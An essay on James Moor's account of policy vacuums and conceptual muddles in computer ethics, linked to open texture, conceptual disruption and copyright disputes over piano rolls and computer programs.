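# Policy vacuums and conceptual muddles: how new technology strains moral rules

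## Moor's account of why computers raise moral problems

A policy vacuum exists when a new capability gives people a choice that no existing rule of conduct adequately covers. A conceptual muddle is uncertainty about which concept a new thing falls under, so that it is unclear how a rule stated in the old terms applies to it. The American philosopher James Moor (1942–2024) brought the two ideas together in 1985 to explain why computers raise moral problems. They are part of a more general question about how far good rules can guide a person, or more recently a machine acting for a person, in situations the makers of the rules never pictured.

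Moor took his first degree in mathematics and joined Dartmouth College's philosophy faculty in 1972, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. He wrote logic programs for students there on a single shared mainframe, and realised that he could watch and record what a student was doing without the student knowing. Dartmouth seems to have had no rule about this, since he had to ask for one. At his request, the college agreed to require a warning whenever a program saved information about its users' activities. In an interview for SIGCAS's *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, a prize from a computing society's group on computers and society, he called this the beginning of Dartmouth's first detailed code of computer ethics. The episode fits well with the theory he published a decade later.

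### Facts, concepts, policies and values

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor defined the field as the analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology, and the formulation and justification of policies for its ethical use. He included software and networks as well as machines. The goal is to produce policies, but in his view good policies also require sorting out facts, concepts and values while the technology keeps changing.

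A case from Moor's *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998), about whether a supervisor may read a subordinate's e-mail, helps to distinguish facts, concepts, policies and values. The relevant facts include whether the firm keeps copies, who can open them, and what the staff have been led to expect. The conceptual question, as Moor put it, is whether e-mail at work is more like correspondence on company stationery, kept in company files, or more like a private telephone call. A policy might be that supervisors may read messages only after giving notice. The values are whatever makes one such policy better than another, such as the employee's security weighed against the firm's resources.

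People usually notice the missing policy first and the unclear concept afterwards, although logically the concept has to come first. Moor did not think people could do this just once, because evaluating a policy may lead them to reconsider the concept, and a new use of the technology may raise both problems again. He also warned that disagreements that seem to be about values are often about facts. For example, programmers who disagree about a programming style may all want code that has few bugs and is easy to maintain, and differ only over whether the style produces it, which can be tested.

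In *Just consequentialism and computing* (1999), Moor counted any rule of conduct as a policy, from formal laws to unwritten guidelines. "Don't steal computer chips" is a policy, and so is "Turn off your computer when you are finished", though the second matters little morally. He liked the word because a policy is binding but allows justified exceptions. Suppose an airline has computers fly its planes, which keeps them on time, and then discovers a bug that may endanger the passengers. It should have human pilots take over the planes in the air and keep the others on the ground. Passengers will lose time, but any rational and impartial person would accept the exception, and the airline could announce it publicly as part of the policy.

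The airline case is not yet a policy vacuum, because the airline has a good policy and a good reason to depart from it. In a vacuum, people have no adequate policy to depart from. Sometimes no policy exists, as appears to have been the case when Moor found that he could watch his students. Sometimes a policy exists but seems inadequate, typically because its makers had a less versatile technology in mind. For example, a Prussian postal order protected the privacy of letters in 1712, and that protection remains part of the law today, yet Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, observes that e-mail often falls outside it. No legislature had to weaken the rule for this to happen, because people moved their correspondence from paper to e-mail.

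Calling a rule inadequate requires a standard. Someone who is content for employers or governments to read e-mail will see no policy vacuum, only a rule about paper that rightly covers nothing else. Moor's standard was the core values, goods that he held most if not all human beings share. His 1999 list was life, happiness, ability, security, knowledge, freedom, opportunity and resources. (The 1998 list lacked opportunity. With it, the initials of the last six spell "ASK FOR", Moor's mnemonic for the goods that people would ask for whatever their projects.) He thought these values common to everyone for a roughly evolutionary reason: individuals and cultures that disregarded them entirely would not last long. He allowed that people rank them differently and that societies distribute them unequally. Having these values does not make a person good, since even the worst villain wants life and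 security for himself. Ethics begins when a person also respects the core values of others. Whether technology can change the list is disputed.

Moor tried his list of core values on web browsing, which was then still fairly new. He imagined several policies a website might follow. It might destroy the data on a visitor's hard disk, or take some without the visitor's knowledge. It might leave a "cookie", a record of the visitor's preferences, without saying so. It might tell the visitor about the cookie, or let the visitor accept or decline it, or leave nothing and take nothing. There was no long-standing custom to follow, but it is not hard to start ranking these policies. Nobody who respects other people's resources can accept the destruction or the theft. Telling the visitor about a cookie is better than leaving it secretly, and also offering a choice is better still, because the visitor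 then has both knowledge and ability. Reasonable people might still dispute whether offering the choice is better than leaving no cookie at all. This seems right as far as it goes, but the example is easy because everybody knows what an erased disk is. The core values can fill a policy vacuum fairly directly when people understand the situation, but it is less clear how much they help when people do not.

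### From a malleable machine to a missing rule

Moor thought that computers leave more gaps of this kind than other inventions do because of their *logical malleability*. People can shape a computer to perform any activity that they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations that connect them. He thought that the usual answers, which cite price, abundance and technical improvement, missed the point. Pencils are also cheap and plentiful. Computers have become smaller, faster and easier to use, but one could say the same of electric can openers, which nobody considers revolutionary.

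Computers are malleable in two ways, which Moor called syntactic and semantic. Syntactically, a programmer can change the operations the machine performs and the states it passes through. Semantically, people can let those states stand for anything they please, from stock-market sales to the path of a spacecraft. The 0s and 1s of machine language only label physical states, and "yin" and "yang" would serve equally well. Moor contrasted this view with the popular picture of the computer as a number cruncher. He thought the choice of picture had practical consequences, since someone who saw computers as big calculators might conclude that scientific work should have priority over word processing.

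From malleability Moor argued to the practical importance of the field. With a little tidying, the argument goes like this:

1. Computers are logically malleable.
2. Because of this, people will apply them to an enormous range of activities.
3. Computers will then transform many of those activities and the institutions around them, which is to say that they will change their basic nature or purpose.
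4. These transformations will leave people with policy vacuums, and with unclear concepts, about how to use computers.
5. Such vacuums are the mark of the basic problems of computer ethics, so the field matters a good deal in practice.

The third step relies on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution in England. In the later eighteenth century, inventors introduced and improved machines, but only limited parts of the economy, such as textiles and agriculture, used them. In the nineteenth century industry permeated the rest of society, and labour unions and new health services emerged along with factories and growing cities. Moor conjectured that computing would follow the same course. He dated its introduction to the forty years before 1985 and thought that permeation was just beginning; by 1998 he believed that the developed countries were well into it. He admitted that he could not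 foresee the details, but several of the changes he sketched in 1985 (executives working from home, payment without cash, teaching over computer networks) are now ordinary. Few people today would contest this part of the argument.

The fourth step needs more care, because an activity can change a great deal while its rules still work. By 1985, businesses had used computers to calculate wages for years, and it was still clear that employers ought to pay what they owed. Moor can reply that a faster payroll is not a transformation in his sense, because the purpose of paying people has stayed the same. That reply is fair, but he then has to show, for each activity, that the purpose has changed and not just the tools. General facts about computers' malleability can't show this, but they do support the claim that if people bring computers into nearly everything, they will transform many activities.

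Moor granted in 1998 that other technologies also create policy vacuums. Medicine, for example, had raised the question of what to do with patients who are brain dead, and with it the question of what counts as life. Computing differs because it produces such cases across a wider range of activities and in steady supply, which is why, as Moor said, there is no comparably prominent toaster ethics or sewing machine ethics.

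Moor knew that not everyone would accept his forecast, so he also gave an argument that doesn't depend on it. Most of what a computer does is invisible to the people who rely on it. Dishonest programmers can exploit this, but honest ones create problems too. A programmer is like a builder whose client has left many details open. American Airlines once promoted a reservation system, SABRE, that sometimes suggested the airline's own flights when better ones were available. But even a programmer trying to write an unbiased system would have to decide in what order to list the airlines and how many flights to show at once, and those decisions favour some interests over others without the user seeing it.

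Sometimes nobody notices an assumption built into a program. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never generated simultaneous, independent malfunctions, and in the accident they faced exactly those. Some calculations are too long for anyone to check in practice. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Moor thought people also had no settled policy for when to trust a calculation like that if it concerned the launch of nuclear weapons.

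### The burglar and the election

For Moor, a basic problem in computer ethics must be one in which the technology is essential and people are uncertain what to do, or even how to understand the situation. He imagined a burglar who steals office equipment, including computers. This case does not qualify. The burglar has acted illegally and wrongly, everybody knows which rule applies, and the case would be no different if the stolen equipment were typewriters.

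Another of Moor's examples of theft makes the boundary less clear. When a bank calculates interest, a fraction of a cent is often left over after rounding, and a programmer had his bank's computer pay these fractions into his own account. Moor agreed that this is ordinary stealing, but he counted it as relevant to the field because the theft depended on the computer's hidden operations and left open what the bank should do to detect and prevent such things. A policy vacuum can therefore exist about how others should respond even when no one doubts that the act itself was wrong.

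Moor's main example of a transformed activity was the American presidential election of 1984. Computers had counted votes for years, and the natural question was how efficiently they did it. In 1984 the television networks also used computers to project the result, and they announced a winner while people were still voting in more than half the states, including New York and California. Moor thought the question had now become "What is a fair election?" He proposed that the sign of a transformation is this shift from asking how well a computer does a job to asking what the job is and why it is worth doing.

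Moor wrote that the projections probably influenced the number and distribution of the votes, but he offered no evidence for this, and the effect might have been small. Even if the broadcasts had not changed whether or how a single Californian voted, some citizens would still have voted knowing the outcome while others did not, and one could still ask whether such an election treats them equally. A rule that every vote must count the same does not settle this conceptual question, since every vote did count the same. The example suits Moor's account well because nobody had given up the old value, and people equally devoted to fair elections could still disagree about the broadcasts.

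### Routine Ethics and Cultural Relativism

By 1998 Moor was defending his account against two rival views. According to the first, which he named Routine Ethics, computing raises no special moral problems. Stealing a computer, for example, falls under the same established laws and norms as stealing a car. According to the second, Cultural Relativism, local customs and laws determine what is right. On this view, the web's moral problems have no solution because the web crosses every border. The United States permits speech that China forbids, and nothing could justify a single standard for both. Moor complained that "Routine Ethics makes computer ethics trivial and Cultural Relativism makes it impossible."

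Moor argued against Cultural Relativism on two grounds. First, when customs conflict, the rule of following local custom does not specify which custom to follow. It could be that of the place where a web page is viewed, the place where it originated, or any place it passed through on the way. Second, every culture can face a policy vacuum at once, leaving no custom to follow. Moor also accused relativists of what he called the Many/Any Fallacy, which is to infer that any practice is acceptable because many are. A travel agent can route a passenger from Boston to Madrid in many ways, but not through the centre of the Earth. He argued that the core values similarly narrow the options, leaving room for disagreement but giving people in different cultures a basis for reasoning.

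Routine Ethics, the view that established moral categories are enough to deal with computing, is harder to dismiss. Deborah Johnson, who wrote one of the first textbooks in the field, had suggested that computers give rise to new species of old moral issues. A reader could accept this and still think that the old categories will do, with some adjustment. Moor replied that the novelty of the species "sometimes infects the genus", meaning that the categories themselves sometimes change and so cannot simply be applied. Copyright, for instance, had protected things that humans could read, until programmers sought protection for code that only machines could read, and the law stretched the category to include it. Moor accepted that routine application sometimes works, as it does for ordinary theft, so he disagreed with Johnson about how often, and how deeply, the old categories change.

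### How the account stands now

Philosophers have mostly received Moor's 1985 paper favorably. The editors of a 2004 textbook, introducing an opening part that shares the paper's title, *What is Computer Ethics?*, judged his definition the most influential since it appeared and praised it for not depending on any particular moral theory. After Moor's death, *Minds and Machines*, a journal he had once edited, published seven articles on him or his work in a single 2025 issue, according to researchr's list of its contents. In one of them, *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, Tavani (2025) credits the 1985 paper with defining and shaping the young field and argues that Moor's theory of privacy deserves more attention than it has had. Tributes are unlikely to be hostile, but the textbook editors had praised Moor's definition two decades earlier.

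Müller remarks that the field's name, "computer ethics", now sounds dated because it directs attention to the machine, while computing is now hidden inside all sorts of devices. Moor might have taken that as a sign that the permeation of computing was complete.

In Moor's 1985 account, ethical work starts only after a technology has arrived and people have noticed the policy gap. Brey (2025), in *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies*, describes the ethics of technology before the late 2000s as reactive and focused on mature technologies, and credits a 2005 paper by Moor with setting the agenda for work that begins earlier in a technology's development. Moor evidently came to think that ethical work should not wait for a policy vacuum to appear.

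The sharpest disagreement in the 2025 issue concerns a 1979 paper, older than the theory of policy vacuums, in which Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this restriction is impossible to keep because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. Moor's own remarks on airline reservations give her some support. If even an unbiased list of flights reflects someone's judgment about what matters, it is hard to see how people could hand a decision to a machine and keep all the values for themselves.

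## How an unclear concept stops a clear rule

Many moral and legal rules have the form "if something is a K, treat it in such-and-such a way". For example, if a letter is private, it should be left unopened. To follow such a rule, people first have to decide whether the thing in front of them is a K. They seldom notice this step because the answer is usually obvious. In a conceptual muddle, the new thing has some of the features by which people used to recognise a K but lacks others, so nobody can tell whether the rule applies, even if everyone accepts it, knows what it is for and has all the ordinary facts.

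Moor's question about e-mail at work has this structure. Suppose everyone in a firm agrees that supervisors may read company papers but not private correspondence. An employee e-mails her doctor from her desk. Her message is personal, like a private telephone call, but it is also a written document on the firm's machines, like a letter on company stationery. Both rules seem to apply to some extent, and they give opposite results. Moor denied that this is a trivial matter of semantics, since a supervisor who opens the message may learn about the employee's health.

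Past practice can leave many cases open, as a simple example, which is not Moor's, shows. Suppose that before e-mail people recognised private correspondence by three marks: its content was personal, it was closed to others in transit, and it travelled by means that the employer did not own. Suppose also that these marks always appeared together or not at all. A sealed letter to one's sister, dropped in a public postbox, had all three. A notice about office furniture, carried round the building by the firm's messenger for anyone to read, had none. Three marks that can each be present or absent allow eight combinations, but people had seen only two of them.

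A complete definition of "private correspondence" in terms of these marks must classify each of the eight combinations as private or not. Past practice settles two of them and leaves six open, so 2⁶ = 64 different definitions fit every case anyone has met. They include "private if the content is personal" and "private only if all three marks are present". Some of the 64 are silly, such as a definition on which one mark makes a message private and two marks do not. We can remove these by requiring that adding a mark never makes a thing less private, which leaves 18 definitions.

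Now suppose that an e-mail at work is personal and closed in transit but travels over the employer's network. Thirteen of the 18 definitions make it private and five do not. That majority doesn't settle the question, because the count measures how many definitions are possible, not how good they are. If a technician can easily read the message in transit, it arguably has only one of the marks, and then 13 of the 18 definitions make it *not* private. Even if the firm decides that personal, closed messages on its network are private, the 13 remaining definitions still disagree about other cases, such as a personal postcard sent from home.

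People had in fact met some mixed cases before e-mail. They had long made private calls from office telephones. These calls are personal, reasonably closed to others, and carried on the employer's line. If everyone already agreed that such calls were private, then e-mail with the same three marks would be private too. Anyone who disagreed would have to find another difference, and an obvious one is that an e-mail leaves a copy in the firm's files, while a call normally leaves nothing behind. This is a fourth mark, which nobody had needed to list before. If people had still seen only two combinations of the four marks, the figures would rise from 64 and 18 to 16,384 and 166. A new technology can therefore make a concept unclear by making a new feature matter, as well as by separating features that used to occur together.

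The choice of concept affects what people count as the facts. Moor observed that we cannot say whether two programs are instances of the same program without some view of what a program is. Similarly, nobody can count the private messages a firm opened last year without first deciding whether its e-mail is private.

People may not always be able to settle the concept before turning to the moral question. Brey (2000), in *Method in Computer Ethics*, reads Moor as saying that much of the conceptual work in the field concerns descriptive concepts, such as what a computer program is. "Private" doesn't fit that description very well, because calling a letter private partly means that other people should leave it alone. A supervisor and a subordinate who disagree about whether e-mail is private may therefore already be disagreeing about how to treat it.

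### Open texture

Moor gave no general explanation of why concepts leave such cases undecided. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann had offered one in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He thought that most of our empirical concepts have what he called an *open texture*. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a term as having open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the term nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the term applies to it. Investigating the object further would not help in such a case, because we have not yet decided whether the word should apply to it.

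Waismann imagined checking whether there is a cat next door. You see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, because they never had to provide for such a case. He made the same point about gold, a seemingly precise concept, by imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. People define a concept to make the distinctions that matter to them, such as between gold and other metals, and overlook the cases their definition doesn't cover.

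These examples are fanciful, but Shapiro and Roberts quote one from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy in which technology creates the problem. The word "mother" used to cause little trouble because the same woman produced the ovum, carried the child and generally brought it up. Now that three different women can do these things, Blackburn thought it fruitless to ask which of them is the *real* mother. People who used the word had presupposed that the three roles go together, much as the people in the e-mail calculation presupposed that their three marks do. When such a presupposition fails, speakers can decide the new cases one way or the other, give the word more than one meaning, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture may remain whichever they do.

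Some philosophers doubt that open texture is as common as Waismann thought. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. Scientists could then discover whether a strange new metal is gold, even if people's use of the word had not settled the question. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature is divided up this way, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, although biologists group them with oranges. Even if the Putnam and Kripke view is right about gold, I doubt that it helps much in classifying e-mail.

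 No science investigates the underlying nature of private correspondence, so people who want an answer will have to supply one.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea of open texture to Wittgenstein's work and argues that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat story does mix the two. A person may be unsure whether the animal next door is an ordinary cat, and may also be unsure what to call it if it isn't. Only the uncertainty about what to call it is a conceptual muddle.

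### No vehicles in the park

In a 1958 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car plainly breaks the rule, and a judge needs no moral reasoning to say so, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars do. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases that its words do not decide.

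Asking what a rule is for may not settle a doubtful case, as Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he adopted the phrase "open texture". The people who banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet, and they were thinking of cars. They had not decided whether to give up some of that peace for children with electric toy cars, because the question had not occurred to them. A rule's purpose can therefore be as incomplete as its wording. The same seems true of e-mail. People who wanted to protect private letters and people who wanted firms to control their own files could both have what they wanted as long as the letters and the files were in different places.

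Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same journal that purpose matters even in the supposedly clear cases. In his example, some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller did not think one could tell from that word alone whether the rule forbids it.

Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of how people apply rules, which researchers have since studied by experiment. In one experiment, 200 volunteers read stories about bans on vehicles in the park, shoes in a house, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The researchers varied whether the act in the story broke the rule's wording, defeated its purpose, did both or did neither. For example, if a rule against shoes is meant to keep the floor clean, someone who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks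 only its wording, while someone who walks in with muddy bare feet defeats only its purpose. Volunteers had an estimated 62 per cent chance of calling the act a violation when it broke only the wording, and a 22 per cent chance when it defeated only the purpose.

This seems to support Hart, but a follow-up with 364 people weakens that support. When the researchers also asked whether the person in the story was morally to blame, participants again rated breaking the rule's wording as a clearer violation than defeating its purpose. When the researchers left that question out, the difference disappeared. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 3.46 for breaking only the wording and 3.54 for defeating only the purpose. Perhaps people who have already had a chance to express blame feel freer to read the rule literally.

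Neither of these experiments involved a muddle, since everybody knew what counted as a shoe. The same researchers also tested 24 borderline stories, which were closer to muddles. In one, a driver dictates a message to his phone although the law forbids sending text messages while driving. One group of volunteers judged whether he had broken the law, another whether he had literally sent a text message, and a third whether he deserved blame. Across the stories, judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated with judgments about the wording (0.55) and about blame (0.61). With only 24 stories, these figures are imprecise, and they do not show which judgment caused which. They do suggest that people still reach a verdict when the wording is unclear, and that the verdict is related to their moral opinion of the act. So even when a rule gives no verdict, the people applying it may not hesitate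 to reach one.

*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a different way of studying the park rule. Participants saw two possible vehicles at a time and, depending on their group, chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of the sign, or the bigger nuisance. Here too, both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the rule influenced judgments about violations.

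### Money and informational enrichment

Waismann's gigantic cat was hypothetical, but computers produce real unforeseen cases all the time. Moor attributed this partly to a process he called *informational enrichment*. People first use a computer as a tool for a job. After a while they cannot do the job properly without it, and eventually they come to see the job itself as largely information processing. By then, their concept of the job may have changed too.

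Moor's main example was money. A paper dollar was once a coupon exchangeable in principle for gold, and the gold was the real money. Then the United States dropped the gold standard and the paper became the money. Credit and debit cards followed. In 1998 Moor did not think the credits on them were money yet, since people could still exchange them for paper, but he expected them to replace paper as paper had replaced gold. Money might then become, he wrote, "an elaborate computable function among people". He had already asked in 1985 whether computer records would have replaced money in a cashless society, or whether the electronic impulses would have become money.

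This shift can stop a rule from working even though nobody has changed it. Suppose an old law lets creditors seize any money they find in a debtor's house. The law is easy to apply to banknotes in a drawer, but it is unclear whether it covers a bank balance that the debtor can spend from a phone on the kitchen table. The money is not in the house if it is a record at the bank, but one could argue that it is if money is the ability to pay.

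Moor probably gave computers too much credit for changes in money. The change from gold to paper did not depend on them, and banks recorded deposits in ledgers long before computers existed. His forecast about war was less accurate still. He pointed to the American effort in the Gulf War to cut off Iraq's communications and radar, and hoped that destroying data might gradually replace killing. War has since become much more computerised, but killing has not become unnecessary.

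A concept can also be enriched without becoming muddled. Shoppers pay by card every day, and no one doubts that they have paid. Moor seems to have recognised this, since he distinguished conceptual shifts from outright muddles. A shift causes trouble when a rule depends on a feature the concept has lost, such as being in a particular house.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

More recent philosophers call these problems *conceptual disruption*. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) defines it as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise the concept, and distinguishes three forms.

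In a *conceptual gap*, people lack any suitable concept for a new thing or its effects. One example is the removal of a baby from an artificial womb. "Birth" doesn't seem quite right, because a birth involves two living beings and this involves only one. In a *conceptual overlap*, more than one existing concept seems to fit and people are unsure which is best. Social robots, for instance, seem alive in some ways and lifeless in others. Moor's e-mail example is also an overlap, because people could model e-mail on either company stationery or private telephone calls. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, similarly describe AI systems as too novel for existing categories but familiar enough that people apply those categories anyway.

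A *conceptual misalignment* is harder to notice. An existing concept seems to fit, so people apply it without hesitation, but the result conflicts with values they would endorse on reflection. For example, a firm might file all e-mail under "company documents" and read whatever it likes, while its staff never think to object. The rule gives a definite answer, but that answer may be bad. This is a disruption in the sense of Hopster et al., but it is not a muddle, because nobody is unsure how to apply the concept.

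Brey thought that Moor had paid too little attention to cases like this. If the typical problem begins when people notice that they lack a policy, researchers will miss practices that look morally neutral but aren't. He wanted them to spend much of their time exposing such practices, as others had done with the hidden politics of search engines. The criticism is a little unfair to Moor, whose example of an airline reservation system was just such a case. But the concept of a muddle does not help anyone find these cases, because the people involved do not feel muddled.

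Hopster et al. acknowledge limits to their scheme. People may disagree about whether a given case is a gap or an overlap. The same technology may also disrupt one culture's concepts and leave another's alone. For example, a robot that seems half alive is less puzzling to people who already ascribe agency to artefacts. And some concepts were never clear. An artificial womb makes people ask what is inside the body and what is outside it, but if they never drew that boundary clearly, the technology has exposed an old muddle and made it urgent.

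Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, object to a common view that disruption is uncertainty about how to apply a concept. They argue that disruption occurred without uncertainty in the early 1990s, when astronomers needed a word for planet-like objects orbiting other stars. The definition of a planet required it to orbit the sun, so everyone agreed that these objects were not planets, and astronomers introduced the term "exoplanet". Marchiori and Scharp propose instead that disruption involves an interruption in the normal working of a concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. They also prefer "conflict" to "overlap", because concepts can overlap harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do in brown dogs.

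If nobody was in any doubt, the discovery of exoplanets may not have interrupted much. The example still helps to distinguish a muddle from a missing word. A rule about planets would clearly not have covered the new objects. Astronomers were not in a muddle about them and only needed to coin a word.

### Other reasons for not knowing what to do

People can also be unsure how to apply a rule because one of its words is vague, even when their concepts are not in a muddle. If a fairground ride admits only tall visitors, the attendant will have doubts about people of middling height. Choosing a cutoff removes the doubt. Shapiro and Roberts suggest 1.835 metres for calling a man tall, but any number near that would do about as well, because everyone already knows that height is what matters. In the e-mail case people don't know which feature matters, so they have no single scale on which to set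 a cutoff. Waismann therefore thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether one is a kind of the other.

Sometimes people are unsure whether a concept applies because they are missing a fact. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA project measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, and it was unclear whether they really had. A badly attached fibre-optic cable turned out to have caused the result. Everyone already knew what it would mean for a neutrino to travel faster than light, and Marchiori and Scharp use the episode to show that people can be uncertain whether a concept applies without the concept itself being disrupted.

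Sometimes people understand the situation well enough, but their values conflict. Brey mentions anonymous speech online, where it is usually clear what people are doing and what part the technology plays. Anonymity may protect an employee who reports a fraud, but it may also protect someone who spreads lies about a neighbour. A better definition of "anonymous" will not show how to weigh the employee's safety against the neighbour's reputation.

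A single case may involve several of these difficulties, which is one reason arguments about new technology are confusing. For example, people may be unsure whether an employee's messages are private, and even those who agree that they are may disagree about whether suspicion of fraud justifies opening them.

A policy vacuum can also exist without a conceptual muddle. Dartmouth had no rule about monitoring students, but it was clear what recording their work without telling them meant, so the college needed only to adopt a policy. Moor acknowledged that filling a vacuum is sometimes simply a matter of establishing a policy.

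People can also write a clear policy by avoiding the unclear concept. A firm can announce that supervisors will not open any message without giving notice, and its staff will know what to expect even if they never agree on whether e-mail is like a letter or a telephone call. A registry office can decide to record the woman who gives birth, whoever supplied the ovum, and its clerks can then fill in their forms without settling what makes someone a mother. Moor's view that the concept logically comes first therefore needs some qualification. But a policy like the registry's works only for the question it was written to answer, and the muddle returns when another rule, such as one about inheritance, depends on who the mother is.

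## Property and authorship: programs, copies and generated works

Copyright law depends on the concepts of "copy" and "author", which people can usually apply without much thought. Nobody may copy a protected work without permission, and the right to give that permission normally belongs first to the work's author. Several times, new technology has made people who accepted both rules unsure what counted as a copy or who counted as an author. Judges have to decide such questions and publish their reasons, so copyright cases are a good record of how people deal with conceptual muddles they can't put off. But a judge who interprets a statute is not necessarily deciding what creators deserve.

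### Music that nobody could read

A player piano takes its instructions from a roll of perforated paper. As the roll moves, each hole lets air into a duct, which triggers a device that sounds a note. In 1902 Americans had at least 70,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers made a million or more rolls. The manufacturers did not have to pay composers for the tunes. A publisher that held the copyright in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", sued a company that sold rolls of them. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, Justice Day (1908) wrote for the US Supreme Court that the rolls were not copies.

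Both sides agreed that copyright was meant to reward people who create things, but they disagreed about what Congress had protected. The publisher thought it was the melody, however anyone recorded it, because music is meant for the ear as writing is meant for the eye. The company thought it was only the printed sheet. For most purposes the two views had given the same answer, because a musician can read sheet music and use it to produce the tune, but a piano roll could only produce the tune.

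Day adopted an expert witness's definition of a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even people who made rolls for a living could not read them as music. Other parts of the statute also seemed to concern visible things. For example, a publisher had to print a copyright notice on a visible part of each copy, and an infringer had to forfeit "every sheet". Day added that on the publisher's view music boxes would infringe too, and that Congress had known about them for years without mentioning them.

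Lindley, an English judge whom Day quoted, thought that a perforated sheet might be a copy if musicians sang or played from it as they do from a printed page. On that view, the same sheet could be a copy or a machine part, depending on how people used it.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the result because earlier decisions supported it, but he thought it gave copyright less scope than its purpose required. In his view the composer's right was in a new arrangement of sounds, which the rolls reproduced. The facts about piano rolls could not settle this disagreement, because Day interpreted "copy" in light of the rest of the statute, while Holmes interpreted it in light of the purpose of copyright. Day conceded that the manufacturers might be enjoying music they had not paid for, but he thought Congress should deal with that.

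Congress did so the next year. It gave composers a separate right over mechanical recordings. Once a composer had allowed one recording, any other manufacturer could make its own for two cents a roll. This was a sensible way to fill the policy vacuum, and it did not require Congress to decide that a roll was a copy. The muddle came back when another rule depended on the word. In 1979, in *Data Cash Systems v. JS&A Group*, a federal judge in Illinois considered a chess computer whose program was stored on a chip. He held that a duplicate of the chip was not a copy of the program, because nobody could see and read it with the naked eye. (The appeal court upheld the result for a different reason, a missing copyright notice.)

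### Idea, expression or process

Moor's first example of a conceptual muddle, in 1985, was how to protect computer programs. He asked whether a program is property at all, or more like an idea or an algorithm, which nobody owns. If it is property, it might be an expression, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents traditionally protect. He also asked whether a machine-readable program is a copy of a human-readable one.

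A programmer writes a program that sorts a list of names line by line, as one writes a book. The lines describe a method, such as comparing neighbouring names and swapping them if they are in the wrong order, and other programmers should presumably be free to use that method. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave its owner no right to stop others using the system. This was fairly easy to apply when the book only described the system and a clerk did the accounts, but a program both describes a method and carries it out when someone runs it on a computer.

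The choice between copyright and patent had large practical consequences. Copyright lasts for decades and doesn't require an author to prove that the work is new to the world, but it leaves others free to use the underlying ideas. To get a patent, an inventor has to persuade an examiner that the invention is new and not obvious. A patent lasts a much shorter time, but it can stop even a competitor who arrived at the same process independently.

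In 1978 a commission that Congress had set up to study copyright and new technology, usually known as CONTU, recommended copyright for computer programs. Few people disputed its starting point, that programs are expensive to write and very cheap to duplicate, so programmers without protection might be unable to recover their costs. But its members disagreed about how the concept of copyright applied to programs. The novelist John Hersey dissented, arguing that a program in the form a computer uses is a machine part and communicates nothing to a human reader. The copyright scholar Melville Nimmer agreed with the recommendation but worried about how far it would extend. As a possible limit, he suggested protecting only programs whose output would itself qualify for copyright. A program that produces a piece of music might then be protected, while one that controls a building's heating would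 not.

Congress largely followed the majority. In 1976 it had already redefined copies as objects from which people can perceive a work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device", which removed Day's requirement that a person be able to read them. But it had left the older law in force for computers until the commission reported. In 1980 it added a definition of a computer program and made clear that copyright covered programs. People can read a book without copying it, but a computer usually copies a program into its memory to run it, so without an exception a program's lawful owner could infringe copyright by using it. Congress therefore allowed owners to make the copies needed to run a program, as well as backups.

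The question of whether copyright covers machine-readable code reached a federal appeals court in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). Franklin had copied fourteen of Apple's operating-system programs so that the computer it sold could run software written for the Apple II. Apple's evidence included the name of one of its programmers, still embedded in Franklin's version. Franklin did not deny copying the programs, but argued that copyright could not cover code not written for people to read, a program built into a chip, or an operating system, which it regarded as a process for running a machine.

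The court rejected each of these arguments. Congress had defined programs as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer, which included both machine code and the text a programmer writes. A chip could be a copy because it was a material object from which a machine could recover the program. Apple was claiming the operating system's instructions, not the method they carried out. The court thought it mattered most whether other programmers could write different instructions to do the same job. If they could, Apple's version was one expression of an idea that everyone remained free to use. Franklin argued that only a few ways of writing the programs would let its machine run all the existing Apple software. The court called this a commercial objective that had no bearing on the "somewhat metaphysical issue" of whether idea and expression had merged.

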